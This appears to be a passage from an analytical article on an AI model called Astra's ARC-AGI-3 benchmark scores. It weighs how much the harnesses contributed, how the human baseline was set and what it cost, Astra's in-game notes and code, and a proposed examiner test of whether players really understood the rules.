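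The Provider Adapter seems to remove a handicap rather than supply answers, because it preserves Astra's own earlier work. Results from another model support this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that retained reasoning and compaction had greatly improved the results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but Sol completed all six with these features. TNW gives Sol's overall score on the Standard harness as 7.8%. Triple that is about 23%, far below Astra's lowest score on the Provider Adapter. If that estimate is roughly right, the same kind of help doesn't bring every model to the same level, and much of Astra's success comes from the model rather than the adapter.

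Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits its launch coverage did this too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

However, Strands Agents, a supplier of harness software, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. If this is correct, a harness can bring a weaker model up to Astra's level, and we would need to know what the harness contributes before giving the model credit. The company was testing its own product, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

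### The people who played

Before launching the test, ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill or experience with puzzles. It set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Leaving out the players who didn't finish probably makes this baseline harder to beat. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

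ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency, because a machine might solve a game but would need to explore much more than a person. It now finds that the leading models, once they have worked out how a game behaves, usually play about as efficiently as people.

The comparison was with ordinary players, though, and they had no scratch pad, while Astra could keep exact notes of where things were and what it planned to do next. Someone who could write down the positions of several moving guards might also need fewer actions, and experienced puzzle players might do better still. The results therefore support the claim that Astra learns these games from less experience than a typical member of the public, but they don't show that it would beat an expert who could take notes.

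The players' pay may also have affected their results. They received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, and they attempted about nine games, or roughly ten minutes per game. This gave them a reason to finish quickly, and trying a move is often quicker than thinking about it. Players with more time and a bonus for using few actions might have narrowed the gap.

Equal spending would have favoured the people. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid for about 117 human sessions even if every player had completed all nine games, for a total of more than a thousand games. ARC Prize also estimates that running a player's brain at 20 watts costs about 0.6 cents of electricity per session, and suggests that this is a closer comparison with the cost of AI. It would be closer only if Astra's cost were also limited to electricity, because a developer's prices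 normally have to cover chips, buildings and staff too.

### Notes and code during the game

Astra's notes are some of the best evidence about what it had learned. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned. In a game with mechanisms that change length, Astra wrote one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. The plan includes only the few facts that matter for the next moves instead of describing the whole board, as we would expect on the compression view. Short notes can be wrong, but if they led to success in few actions, they probably captured how the game worked.

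On a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened, which is direct evidence of prediction. A scientist would also correct a model when its predictions fail.

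ARC Prize warns against comparing these results with the human ones, because the human players couldn't run code. A fair comparison would need programmers with the same software and some time to practise, since most members of the public couldn't write a program to plan a route past moving guards, even with a laptop. Until someone runs that comparison, we can't say whether Astra would keep its advantage over people who can also write code.

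ARC-AGI-3 measures generalisation and approximate prediction indirectly. A player who finishes a new level in few actions has probably carried over what they learned earlier and can foresee what most moves will do. The games are simpler than most things that experts study. Their rules are fixed and their goals are closed-ended, as ARC Prize acknowledges. Each game is a program, so a complete description of its rules exists, whereas a complete description of a disease might be too long for any doctor to use.

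### Asking players for the rule

A player can also finish a level by relying on a shortcut. Suppose a door opens whenever the player steps on a red tile, and the red tile is always the leftmost one. One player may think the colour matters and another may think the position does. Either player could be a person or a machine, and both would get through every door and get the same score until the designer moved the red tile.

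An examiner could pause the game and ask both players to state the rule, predict what will happen if they step on a blue tile at the far left, and say what would change if the red tile were in the middle. The examiner could then move the red tile to the middle and let them continue. Both would have the same notes, software and number of moves, and the examiner would score their explanations, predictions and play separately. Separate scores would show differences that a score for finishing the game would miss. For example, Astra and a programmer with a laptop might both get past the guards, but only one might be able to say what would happen if the patrol walked the other way round.
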